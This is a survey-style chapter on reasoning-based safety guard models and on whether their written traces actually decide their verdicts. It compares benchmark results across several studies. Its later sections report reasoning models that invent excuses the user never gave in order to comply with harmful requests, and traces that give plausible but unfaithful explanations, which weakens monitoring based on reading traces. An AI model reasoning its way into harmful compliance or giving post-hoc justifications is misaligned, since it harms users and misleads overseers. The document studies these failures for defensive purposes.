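A chat model's refusal depends on whether the model detected the harm, which rules it applied, and how it worded its answer. A guard model only labels the user's request, and often the reply, and other software acts on the label. Guard models are useful for studying what models learn from reasoning traces because researchers can check every label against a labelled dataset and change the policy by replacing it in the prompt.

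### Labels with and without reasoning

Most guard models output only a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers usually train them on thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy. The classifier learns to separate the harmful examples from the rest without being given the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the harmful examples have in common, and it must be retrained when the policy changes.

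A reasoning guard receives the policy along with the content and writes a trace before its label. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, a guard released in November 2025, the policy describes a technical-support chatbot that must not give financial advice. A user gets help with a printer and then asks which stocks to buy. The guard writes that the policy excludes investment recommendations and labels the message harmful. A guard with a fixed definition of harm would let the question through, because it would be harmless in almost any other setting.

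Researchers usually score guards by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful items that the guard flags, $FP$ is the number of harmless items that it flags, and $FN$ is the number of harmful items that it misses. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful items, and a guard flags 90 items, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84. F1 weights false alarms and missed harms equally, so two guards with the same F1 can differ a lot in how much harmless content they block.

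### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason before labelling. They combined four moderation datasets into 127,544 examples, two-thirds of them from WildGuardTrain. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, in three or four short steps per example. These traces are explanations written on request, because GPT-4o is not a large reasoning model. Each model learned to write the steps and then assign up to three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

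A second stage concentrates on hard cases. The fine-tuned student labels each training example several times, with enough randomness for its outputs to vary. If some of the verdicts are right and others wrong, the example counts as hard, and Liu and colleagues pair one right output with one wrong one. To find more hard cases, they also trained three extra students on different parts of the data and pooled the results, which gave 14,000 to 23,000 pairs depending on the student's size. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the right output more likely relative to the wrong one:

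$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(c^{+},v^{+})}{P_{\text{ref}}(c^{+},v^{+})}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(c^{-},v^{-})}{P_{\text{ref}}(c^{-},v^{-})}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the reasoning, $v$ is the verdict, a plus marks the output with the right verdict, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the student before this stage. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the student close to that earlier version. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher when more of the student's attempts were wrong. Only the verdict determines which output counts as right, so this stage also rewards poor reasoning that ends in the right verdict.

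The table shows average F1 over the three labelling tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardTrain | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.789 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 0.747 | 0.727 | 0.675 |
| Reasoning and labels, all four datasets | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| The same, then preference training | 0.820 | 0.826 | 0.840 |

The 8B student trained with reasoning scores about 0.045 higher than the one trained on WildGuardTrain's labels alone. Its lead over the student trained on labels from all four datasets is 0.16, but that gap is a poor measure of what reasoning adds. Adding the other three datasets made the label-only 8B student much worse, mainly because its score for detecting refusals fell from 0.877 to 0.566. Something probably went wrong in how that student learned from the mixture. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that outputs only labels, averages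 0.820 on the same tests, about 0.02 below the full GuardReasoner method. Preference training adds 0.01 or less at every size.

With reasoning, the 8B student writes about 260 tokens per item and takes 36 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for the label-only version.

Liu and colleagues also suspected that many of GuardReasoner's errors were errors in the datasets. They asked three annotators to relabel items on which the guard disagreed with the original label. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's F1 on harmful requests rose from 0.811 to 0.899, while Llama Guard 3's barely moved, from 0.685 to 0.694. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the corrections were bound to favour GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent mistakes and were shown its predictions and explanations.

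### NVIDIA's comparison with and without reasoning

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a cleaner comparison at NVIDIA. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTrain. One copy learned to output only the labels, and another learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces to write out its reasoning before the labels. The researchers read 100 of R1's traces, found repetition, overlong deliberation and mentions of the answer, and built filters to remove or regenerate such traces.

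Besides the standard tests, which use familiar definitions of harm, two benchmarks supply custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and prompt injection, in which a text tries to override a model's instructions. CoSA has five settings, each with its own rules, including game development, book publishing and a public prosecutor's office. A CoSA policy may allow content that counts as harmful in the training data, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case.

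| Student | Standard tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Full traces, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
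| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, reasoning raises F1 by only 0.009. The gain comes from a few tests, such as XSTest responses, where F1 rises from 0.879 to 0.938. On responses in the Aegis 2.0 test set, F1 falls from 0.812 to 0.770.

The custom-policy gain is larger, at 0.033, but nearly all of it comes from CoSA, where F1 rises by 0.064. On DynaGuardrail, F1 rises by only 0.005, and even that gain is doubtful because the reasoning student did better on the finance part but worse on the other three. Its plain mean across the four parts is 0.876, compared with 0.885 for the label-only student.

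Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between DynaGuardrail's policies and the training categories. This explanation fits the general safety part, but it fits the bans on financial and tax advice less well because WildGuardMix has no such category. A better explanation may be that DynaGuardrail mostly adds prohibitions, while CoSA also lifts them. Label-only training improved Llama's DynaGuardrail score by 0.125 but did nothing for CoSA, where the student has to set aside a verdict it has learned. If traces teach a student to apply the policy it is given, they should help most in such cases. In the game-development setting, F1 was 0.720 for the label-only student and 0.865 for the one trained with traces.

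The evidence is thin, though. CoSA has only five policies, and the reasoning student's score on it varied more across repeated runs (standard deviation 0.020) than its score on DynaGuardrail (0.006). The result also mostly disappeared when Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller student, Gemma 3 4B. Traces raised its F1 on the standard tests from 0.807 to 0.830, a larger gain than Llama's, but raised its custom-policy average only from 0.831 to 0.834. Its CoSA score rose slightly, while its DynaGuardrail score fell, including a drop from 0.874 to 0.745 on tax advice.

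Giving the guard the policy may matter more than training it to reason about the policy. The original WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, averaged 0.688 on the two custom benchmarks. The label-only Llama student, trained on the same collection, averaged 0.845. That gap is almost five times the gap between the students with and without traces, though the policy may not explain all of it because WildGuard and the Llama student have different base models.

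### How much data and how much reasoning

A student trained on 5,000 examples with traces did as well on the standard tests as one trained on the whole dataset, which is more than 15 times larger. A student trained on 500 examples still reached an F1 of 0.828, but it made 50 passes through them instead of the usual five, so it processed as many examples in total as the student with 5,000. In a separate test with four random sets of 500 and no extra passes, average F1 was 0.746, lower than Llama's before any training. So a small set of examples can be enough if the student sees it many times.

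Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less data than ordinary ones. But they did not train students on labels alone with 500 or 5,000 examples, and a classifier that starts from a capable chat model might also learn most of what it needs from a few thousand labels.

They also had R1 shorten its traces, which average 15 sentences and about 300 tokens. The shortest versions have one sentence and about 15 tokens. Students trained on the full and one-sentence traces scored the same on the standard tests, much as short traces matched long ones in Zhang and colleagues' tests of refusals. On custom policies, the student trained on one-sentence traces scored 0.854, compared with 0.878 for full traces, and kept less than a third of the gain from reasoning. One sentence is enough to name a familiar type of harm, but possibly not to work out how an unusual policy applies. One-sentence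 reasoning adds 35% to the time per item, compared with 171% for full reasoning.

In dual-mode training, half of the examples include a trace, and a tag in the prompt sets whether the student writes one. With reasoning turned off, this student scored 0.847 on the standard tests, compared with 0.832 for the student trained only on labels. Learning from traces therefore improved the student's labels even when it wrote no trace. On custom policies, the same student scored higher with reasoning on (0.868) than off (0.855), so writing the trace seems to help a little there.

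Extra training on hard examples helped less. A trained guard model labelled each training example four times and got all four labels right for 85% of them. A second round of fine-tuning that repeated the examples it got right two or three times raised F1 by about 0.005. The examples it never got right were more likely to be mislabelled in the training data. Reinforcement learning on the hard examples lowered the average by about 0.01.

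Training on varied rules helped more. Sreedhar and colleagues added 1,080 conversations, with traces from R1, in which each chatbot has its own instructions about permitted topics. This raised the custom-policy average from 0.871 to 0.893 and the CoSA score from 0.862 to 0.909. WildGuardMix uses one list of harms throughout, so a student can learn to ignore the list and still label every example correctly, which it can't do when the rules change between conversations. Sreedhar and colleagues did not test a student trained only on the labels from the same conversations, so the improvement may come more from the changing rules than from the traces.

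### The teacher already knew the verdict

GPT-4o and R1 did not decide whether the content in these datasets was harmful. In both projects, the teacher received the correct label along with the content and had to explain it. STAR-1's teacher saw a prompt $p$ and a policy $\pi$, and produced its own reasoning and answer. A guard's teacher also sees $v^{*}$, the verdict recorded in the dataset, so the reasoning is a sample from

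$$c\sim T(\cdot\mid p,\pi,v^{*}).$$

For WildGuardMix, NVIDIA gives R1 a list of harm categories, the conversation and its labels, and instructs it to "determine why the prompt and response fall into the harmful categories". NVIDIA uses the same wording when the label is harmless. R1 must not mention that it has seen the labels, and the filters remove traces in which it does.

The student therefore learns its verdicts from the people and models that labelled the dataset, and only the justifications from the teacher. This explains how a student can outperform its teacher, as GuardReasoner 8B does by averaging 0.841 on the three tasks, against 0.786 for GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. (GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because it declined to process over a third of the inputs and the scoring counted each of those as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal".) Taking the verdicts from the dataset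 also limits what these studies can show about the teacher's judgment. They test whether learning an explanation along with each label helps a student, and a teacher with poor judgment might still write good explanations for verdicts supplied by others.

Showing the teacher the label lets it explain every example. If it had to reach its own verdict, researchers would discard the examples it got wrong, and the remaining data would contain fewer hard cases. SafeChain's filter probably had this effect.

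But a teacher that is given the labels will also write explanations for the wrong ones. Suppose a dataset wrongly marks a question about killing a Python process as harmful. The teacher has to justify that label, and the student then learns a bad argument as well as a bad label. A teacher given the answer can also justify it without weighing the evidence against it. The student has to label new content without being given the answer, and its training examples may show little of the weighing this requires. Neither project trained a second student on traces written without the labels, so the size of these effects is unknown.

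### Filtering the justifications

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, use the same approach but check whether each explanation holds up. They are concerned that a guard may identify a danger in its reasoning but still give the label "harmless", or the reverse. They say that R1 receives a policy with eight areas of risk and 25 categories, an input from GuardReasoner's training data, and the correct label, but the teacher prompt they print has no place for the label.

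A model acting as judge then gives each trace two scores. Policy grounding, $S_{\text{pg}}$, measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and decision entailment, $S_{\text{de}}$, measures whether the label follows from the reasoning. A trace stays in the training data if the weighted average

$$S_{\text{pec}}=\lambda S_{\text{pg}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{de}}$$

reaches a threshold. Because this is an average, a strong score can make up for a weak one. With equal weights and a threshold of 7 out of 10, for instance, a trace with 10 for grounding and 4 for entailment would pass, even though 4 means that the reasoning and the label partly contradict each other.

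In a second stage of training, Wang and colleagues identify the attention heads that contribute most to writing the reasoning and those that contribute most to choosing the label. They then penalise the student when the activity of the two groups, or the difference between them, departs from a pattern they recorded on the most consistent traces.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reaches an average F1 of 0.816 on requests and 0.817 on responses, compared with 0.808 and 0.812 for GuardReasoner 8B. The lead is small and may come from the base model. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, the model underlying GuardReasoner 8B, the resulting classifier scored 0.806 and 0.809, slightly below GuardReasoner.

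Their ablations, in which they remove one component at a time, are more informative because the base model stays the same.

| Qwen2.5 7B student | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| Filter without policy grounding | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Filter without decision entailment | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Both filters, no internal alignment | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| Full method | 0.816 | 0.817 |

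Checking the traces against the policy adds 0.016 to 0.017, about twice as much as checking them against the label. The teacher already had the label, so most of its traces presumably supported it, and misreading the policy was the more likely error. All the students learned to write reasoning in the same format, so this gain is modest evidence that the content of a trace matters.

Wang and colleagues also report that their students' own reasoning is more consistent with the policy and the verdict. They measured this with the same $S_{\text{pec}}$ they used to select the training data, so some of the improvement comes from that selection. It would take a different kind of test to show whether a guard's reasoning determines its verdict. They did not train a label-only student or use custom policies, so ConsisGuard can't show whether better-grounded traces help a guard follow rules it hasn't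 seen.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, both far larger than the guards above. Developers give the model their own policy along with the content to classify. For example, a gaming forum might use a policy for finding posts about cheating, and a review site might use one for finding reviews that look fake.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the models several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy.

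The table compares them with the general-purpose gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from.

| Size | Original gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |

On the same test, Safety Reasoner, the guard that OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. These figures look low partly because an item counts as correct only if the guard is right on every policy. A guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right on only 48% of items. The extra training raised accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points over the original gpt-oss models. On two public moderation datasets, where each item has one set of labels, it raised F1 by only 0.025 to 0.042. As in NVIDIA's study, training seems to matter more when the guard must follow unfamiliar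 or overlapping rules, though there is no label-only version here for comparison.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a platform handles. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs review and passes only that to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning traces may contain language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

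OpenAI has not disclosed whether the gpt-oss-safeguard models learned from another model's traces, so it would be wrong to call them distilled. OpenAI describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and as an open implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. It initially trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The model writes its own reasoning without seeing the experts' label, which only determines the reward. If the gpt-oss-safeguard models learned the same way, their traces are attempts to reach a verdict, whereas GuardReasoner's students learned from explanations of a verdict already given.

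### NVIDIA's released guards

NVIDIA turned its study into a product, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a Gemma 3 4B model with reasoning that can be switched on or off. NVIDIA trained it on one-sentence traces, conversations with varied topic rules, and ordinary safety data. The documentation confirms that the traces explain labels already in the datasets, but is less clear about which models generated them. One passage names Qwen3-32B, and another adds DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. All three are reasoning models, so the guard does fit the usual meaning of distillation.

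Turning reasoning on lowers average F1 from 0.848 to 0.842 on standard tests but raises it from 0.857 to 0.868 on custom policies. NVIDIA therefore recommends the faster mode without reasoning for ordinary safety categories, and reasoning for complex or new policies.

The next version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), came out in June 2026. It has the same base model but also handles images and 12 languages. It names two much larger teachers, Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3-Next-80B, and lists the earlier guard's reasoning dataset among its sources. It does not state whether the new teachers saw the correct labels.

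For this model, the average advantage of reasoning on custom policies has nearly disappeared. The unweighted average over DynaGuardrail's four parts is 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it, and over CoSA's five settings it is 0.82 without and 0.83 with. F1 changes much more in some individual settings. Reasoning raises it from 0.72 to 0.83 for game development and lowers it from 0.86 to 0.73 for film production. Neither mode is reliably better, so a developer would have to test both on their own policy.

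A sample trace from the same documentation suggests one reason longer reasoning may not help. A user asks about dietary supplements for lowering cholesterol, and the policy allows general health advice. The guard finds the relevant rule and reaches its verdict in a few sentences. More than half of the trace is then about whether the output should include a line on the assistant's response, though the assistant hasn't responded.

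## Does the written reasoning decide the verdict?

A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may have used that reasoning to reach the verdict, or it may have settled on the verdict while reading the request and then written reasoning to match. The output looks the same in both cases. In the second case, a student model trained on safety traces has learned to justify its verdicts, not to deliberate, and better reasoning in the training data won't help it with requests it misjudges as it reads them. Anyone checking a decision by reading the trace would also learn little about what caused it.

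The written reasoning seems least likely to decide the verdict in guard models, because the teacher models for GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's guards could see the correct label when they wrote the reasoning. Researchers can check this in three ways. They can remove the reasoning from the training data and see whether accuracy falls. They can resample, having the model write new reasoning for the same input several times and counting how often the verdict changes. Or they can train a probe to predict the verdict from the model's internal state before the model has written it.

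### Removing the reasoning from a guard

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) applied all three tests to GuardReasoner-type guards. For the removal test, Na trained one version of Llama 3.2 1B on the reasoning and then the labels from GuardReasoner's training examples, and another on the labels alone. Both versions used the same data, optimiser and schedule, and Na repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

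| Model | Reasoning and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT, 395 million | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between seeds. T5, an older and much smaller model, did seven points worse with reasoning. Na puts little weight on that result, because T5 may be bad at recovering from its own mistakes in a long text.

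ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs a label without generating text. Na released this version as LeanGuard. It scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50), with about a hundredth of the computation. This shows that a guard can score as well on these tests without reasoning. It doesn't show how much reasoning adds to a given model, because LeanGuard's architecture and pretraining also differ from GuardReasoner's.

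The Llama result contradicts GuardReasoner's own comparison, in which reasoning added over six points at this size. Na used the same base model, data and scoring rules, so GuardReasoner's label-only student was probably poorly trained, as its 8B counterpart also seemed to be. If so, most of that gain came from comparison with a weak baseline.

Na concludes that reasoning adds nothing at either 1 or 3 billion parameters. The evidence at 3 billion is weaker, because it shows only that GuardReasoner 3B didn't beat the encoder, and there was no label-only 3B model for comparison. The tests also use fixed, familiar categories of harm. NVIDIA's comparison found almost no gain from reasoning on tests of that kind, but a larger gain when the policy changed. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, which these benchmarks don't contain.

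### What stable verdicts can and can't show

Na also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that reasoning helps. A guard generates its reasoning $R$ from the input $X$, so $R$ can't contain any information about the correct label $Y$ that $X$ lacks:

$$I(Y;R\mid X)=0.$$

But the same is true of the working in a long multiplication, which adds no information to the two numbers and still makes the answer much easier to find. Na accepts this, and so the argument depends on measurement. Let $\hat y_0$ be the verdict the guard would give at first sight and $\hat y$ the verdict it gives after reasoning. If

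$$\Pr[\hat y=\hat y_0]\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

then reasoning corrects a mistaken first impression on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs.

To estimate $\epsilon$, Na had the reasoning guard write several new traces for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. However, every verdict compared was reached after a trace, so the test doesn't measure the guard's verdict before reasoning, $\hat y_0$. Stable verdicts could mean that the verdict was settled before the guard wrote any reasoning, or that every sampled trace led to the right answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues make the same point about refusals. A more direct test would force the guard to give its label before any reasoning and compare that with the label it gives afterwards.

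To try to close this gap, Na trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to the states at an early and a middle token of the trace. The probe's average probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 at both the early token and the verdict. Na takes this to mean that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes the trace.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The early token is already part of the trace, so the probe doesn't measure the guard's state before it began to write. The average could also stay flat while the reasoning shifted the verdict in opposite directions on different inputs. As with Yin and colleagues' probe, a high reading may reflect only a dangerous subject. The probe does show that much of the information behind the verdict is present early on, and that the reasoning doesn't strengthen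 it on average.

Na repeated the resampling test on guards that read images as well as text. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, took GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters, and sampled five traces per input. The flip rate is the probability that two independent traces $c$ and $c'$ lead to different verdicts:

$$\phi=\Pr[\hat y(c)\ne\hat y(c')].$$

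$\phi$ was 2.5% for text and 7.8% for images. These figures are low, but the trace could still matter a great deal on a minority of inputs. For example, if a guard always gave the same label on 95% of inputs and was evenly split on the other 5%, two traces would disagree on half of that 5%, and $\phi$ would be 2.5%.

Trace length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right (−0.03). This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because a guard may write more about harder inputs, which would hide any benefit from the extra length.

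Na also built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. It was slightly better than the reasoning guard at judging responses (F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) and worse at judging requests (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the gap on requests came from two image tests. Na suspects that the image encoder caused this, not the missing reasoning, partly because the reasoning guard directed only about 6% of its attention to the image when it gave its verdict. The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so, as Na says, this isn't a controlled comparison. On text requests, the reasoning guard's clearest advantages were on prompts with ambiguous intent, where deliberation ought to help.

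ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard takes about ten seconds. Speed matters when judging responses because a fast guard can check an answer after every sentence and stop it partway.

Another drawback of writing the reasoning first is that a guard's scores are almost always extreme by the time it reaches its label. In Na's measurements on GuardReasoner-VL, 99.8% of the scores were practically zero or one. A platform that wants few false alarms then has almost no middle range in which to set a stricter threshold. With false alarms held to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while GuardReasoner 1B caught only 10.1%.

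### Guards that reason without writing

Removing the written reasoning also removes the extra computation that goes into producing it. Two guards keep some of that computation without writing out the reasoning. The guard in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds its own internal state back in as the next input a few times before giving its labels. These steps are called latent reasoning. Training starts with GuardReasoner's written explanations and replaces them with latent steps in three stages, one for each labelling task. The finished guards take an average of 1.6 to 3.3 latent steps per input, whereas GuardReasoner writes more than 260 tokens.

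The most useful part of the work is a set of controls in which the researchers trained the finished GuardReasoner models further in different ways under matched settings. The figures are average F1 across the three tasks.

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Written reasoning and labels | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
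| Latent reasoning and labels | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Written reasoning beat labels alone by about half a point at 1B and 8B but did slightly worse at 3B, which is close to the result of LeanGuard's removal test. Latent reasoning beat labels alone by 1.2 to 2.1 points at every size, so some computation before the verdict seems to help, even if writing it out doesn't. The table reports single runs, and all these models had already learned from written explanations, so part of the label-only guards' accuracy may come from reasoning they no longer write.

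Liu and colleagues also trained a separate small model to write an explanation when a human reviewer wants one. A model acting as judge accepted 86% of its explanations for the 3B guard and 88% for the 8B guard. The judge still accepted 84% when they trained the explainer without access to the guard's internal states. An explainer can evidently write a convincing account without information about how the guard reached its verdict, so a plausible trace is poor evidence of how a guard decides.

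LR-GUARD, from Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, is closer to ordinary distillation. Its teacher writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a request, then the most plausible harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. The student has 32 extra input tokens in three groups, one for each of those stages, and processes them all in a single pass. Training pulls the student's internal state for each group, $z_i$, towards the teacher's state for the matching written stage, $h_i$:

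$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[1-\cos(h_i,z_i)\right].$$

The loss is zero when the two states point in the same direction at all three stages. The student also learns from the correct labels. Its F1 was higher than the teacher's in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and the two never differed by more than 1.5 points. So the student can omit the teacher's text with almost no drop in accuracy, and it runs about 19 times faster on single inputs.

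Islam and colleagues then tested whether the student uses these latent states by replacing each request's states with those from another request in the same test set. States from a request with the opposite label generally lowered the student's confidence in the correct verdict, while states from one with the same label raised it on average. The states clearly influence the verdict, but the swap doesn't show that the student deliberates, because a state that encoded only "this looks harmful" would pass the test as well as one that encoded a comparison of two readings.

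### When the model has to answer

Removing the reasoning has large effects on the safety of chat models, lowering it in some cases and raising it in others, which suggests that the reasoning influences the verdict. STAR-1's R1-distilled students were less safe when their training data contained no reasoning. However, R1-distilled models without added safety training became much safer when Jeung and colleagues closed the reasoning block immediately.

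Yamaguchi and colleagues used resampling to study this in four open reasoning models, three of them distilled. They took 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and had each model write five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be all the scores for prompt $i$, and $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ the scores for answers that follow its trace $j$. The comparison is between two standard deviations, averaged over prompts and traces:

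$$\sigma[\mathbf{s}_i]\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}].$$

Suppose a prompt has two traces, and the model always refuses after one and always complies after the other. Then $\sigma[\mathbf{s}_i]$ is 0.5 and $\sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}]$ is 0, because the choice of trace accounts for all the variation. If the trace made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about equal.

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment, the deviation given a trace was only 0.003, so the same trace almost always led to the same verdict. Many prompts produced the same outcome whatever the trace, as most inputs do for guards. Each model also had prompts that it refused after some traces and complied with after others.

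The researchers then looked at where in the trace the outcome settles. They chose 32 such prompts for each of two models and had the model finish each trace ten times from the end of every sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually over the trace. For the R1-distilled 8B model, they often converged after the first sentence.

For one harmful prompt, an opening in which the model treated the question as its own puzzle led to near-total compliance across 15 continuations (an average score of 0.98). An almost identical opening that described someone else asking the question led to refusal every time. The same openings had similar effects on the R1-distilled 7B model, which learned from the same teacher. The results don't follow a simple rule about wording, though, because another opening that treated the question as the model's own mostly led to refusal.

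The opening sentence decides the outcome, but it contains no argument, and its two versions differ only in whose question it is. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating traces may produce "reasoning that has the form of deliberation without its full function". This guess is reasonable, but the two models also differ in size and safety training, and the prompts were chosen to be prompts where the trace mattered. The guess does fit the success of SafePath, which trains only the opening sentence.

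### Reasoning towards compliance

A trace can also lead a model to abandon a correct judgment. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, with no harmful material in the training data. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts, while their reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. In roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, the trace contained an excuse that the user never gave, such as that the request was for research or a story.

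Like the R1-distilled models in *R1-ACT*, these models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the traces with such an excuse, the model wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach had three of the models label the same prompts as safe or unsafe, they labelled 95% to 99% correctly.

A judge model flagged each excuse as it appeared in a trace, and the reasoning model then rewrote that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. To measure the effect of the excuses, the experiment compared how far the original and rewritten sentences moved the model's internal state along two directions, one associated with complying and the other with seeing the request as harmful.

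| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse itself causes the shift. The test measures only internal states, but a second experiment links those states to the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the state back towards "harmful" just after an excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals.

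Yong and Bach mixed 50 of STAR-1's examples into a 7B model's training data, and the model then refused over 95% of harmful prompts. Yet about 37% of its safe responses still had an excuse somewhere in the trace. The training had made the model less compliant overall, so it refused despite the excuse. In these cases, the safety traces made the verdict depend less on the written reasoning, which is closer to the switch view than to the idea that students learn to reason better.

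### Answers that depart from the reasoning

If the trace decided everything, the answer would always follow it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, measured how often it doesn't. Sampling a handful of answers can miss rare bad ones, so their method explores a model's most probable answers first and adds up the probability of those that pass an automatic check and those that fail it. The true probability of passing, $P$, must then lie within

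$$P_{\text{passed}}\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-P_{\text{failed}}.$$

If the answers explored so far that pass account for 58% of the total probability and those that fail account for 9%, $P$ is between 0.58 and 0.91. A case counts as risky when the upper limit falls below 0.9, because the model then has more than a 10% chance of giving an answer that fails.

They sampled 50 traces for each of ten prompts per task from the R1-distilled 14B model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. On prompts meant to draw out toxic language, the models usually kept to a decision to refuse once they had written it in the trace. After such traces, the answer was risky 5.8% of the time for the R1-distilled model and 3.0% for Qwen3. After traces without a decision to refuse, it was risky more than half the time. For the R1-distilled model, seven of the ten prompts led to risky answers after some traces and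 safe answers after others, much as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' results.

On a code-writing task, when the draft code in a trace passed a security check, the final answer was still risky 22% of the time for the R1-distilled model and 49% of the time for Qwen3. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the security problem arises, and the final answer included that line, so the model hadn't reversed a decision. Anyone relying on the trace to catch unsafe code would still miss the problem.

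### Labelling and acting

Written reasoning probably matters more when a model has to act than when it has to label. The best evidence is that Yong and Bach's models could label harmful requests almost perfectly and still reason their way into helping with them. A label is a short answer to a single question, and most of the information it requires is usually in the text. A chat model has to decide how to handle a request, and it also starts planning its reply in the trace. Once it has started planning a helpful reply, the answer tends to follow that plan.

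However, these results aren't directly comparable. The guards learned from explanations of known labels, so their reasoning may seldom change an initial judgment. Yamaguchi and colleagues included borderline prompts and then examined those with unstable outcomes, while Na averaged over whole benchmarks. A fairer test would have one model both label and respond to the same ambiguous requests, resampling the reasoning for each task. If the difference comes from responding rather than labeling, the responses should change from trace to trace much more often than the labels do.

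## Do students handle cases and policies unlike their training data?

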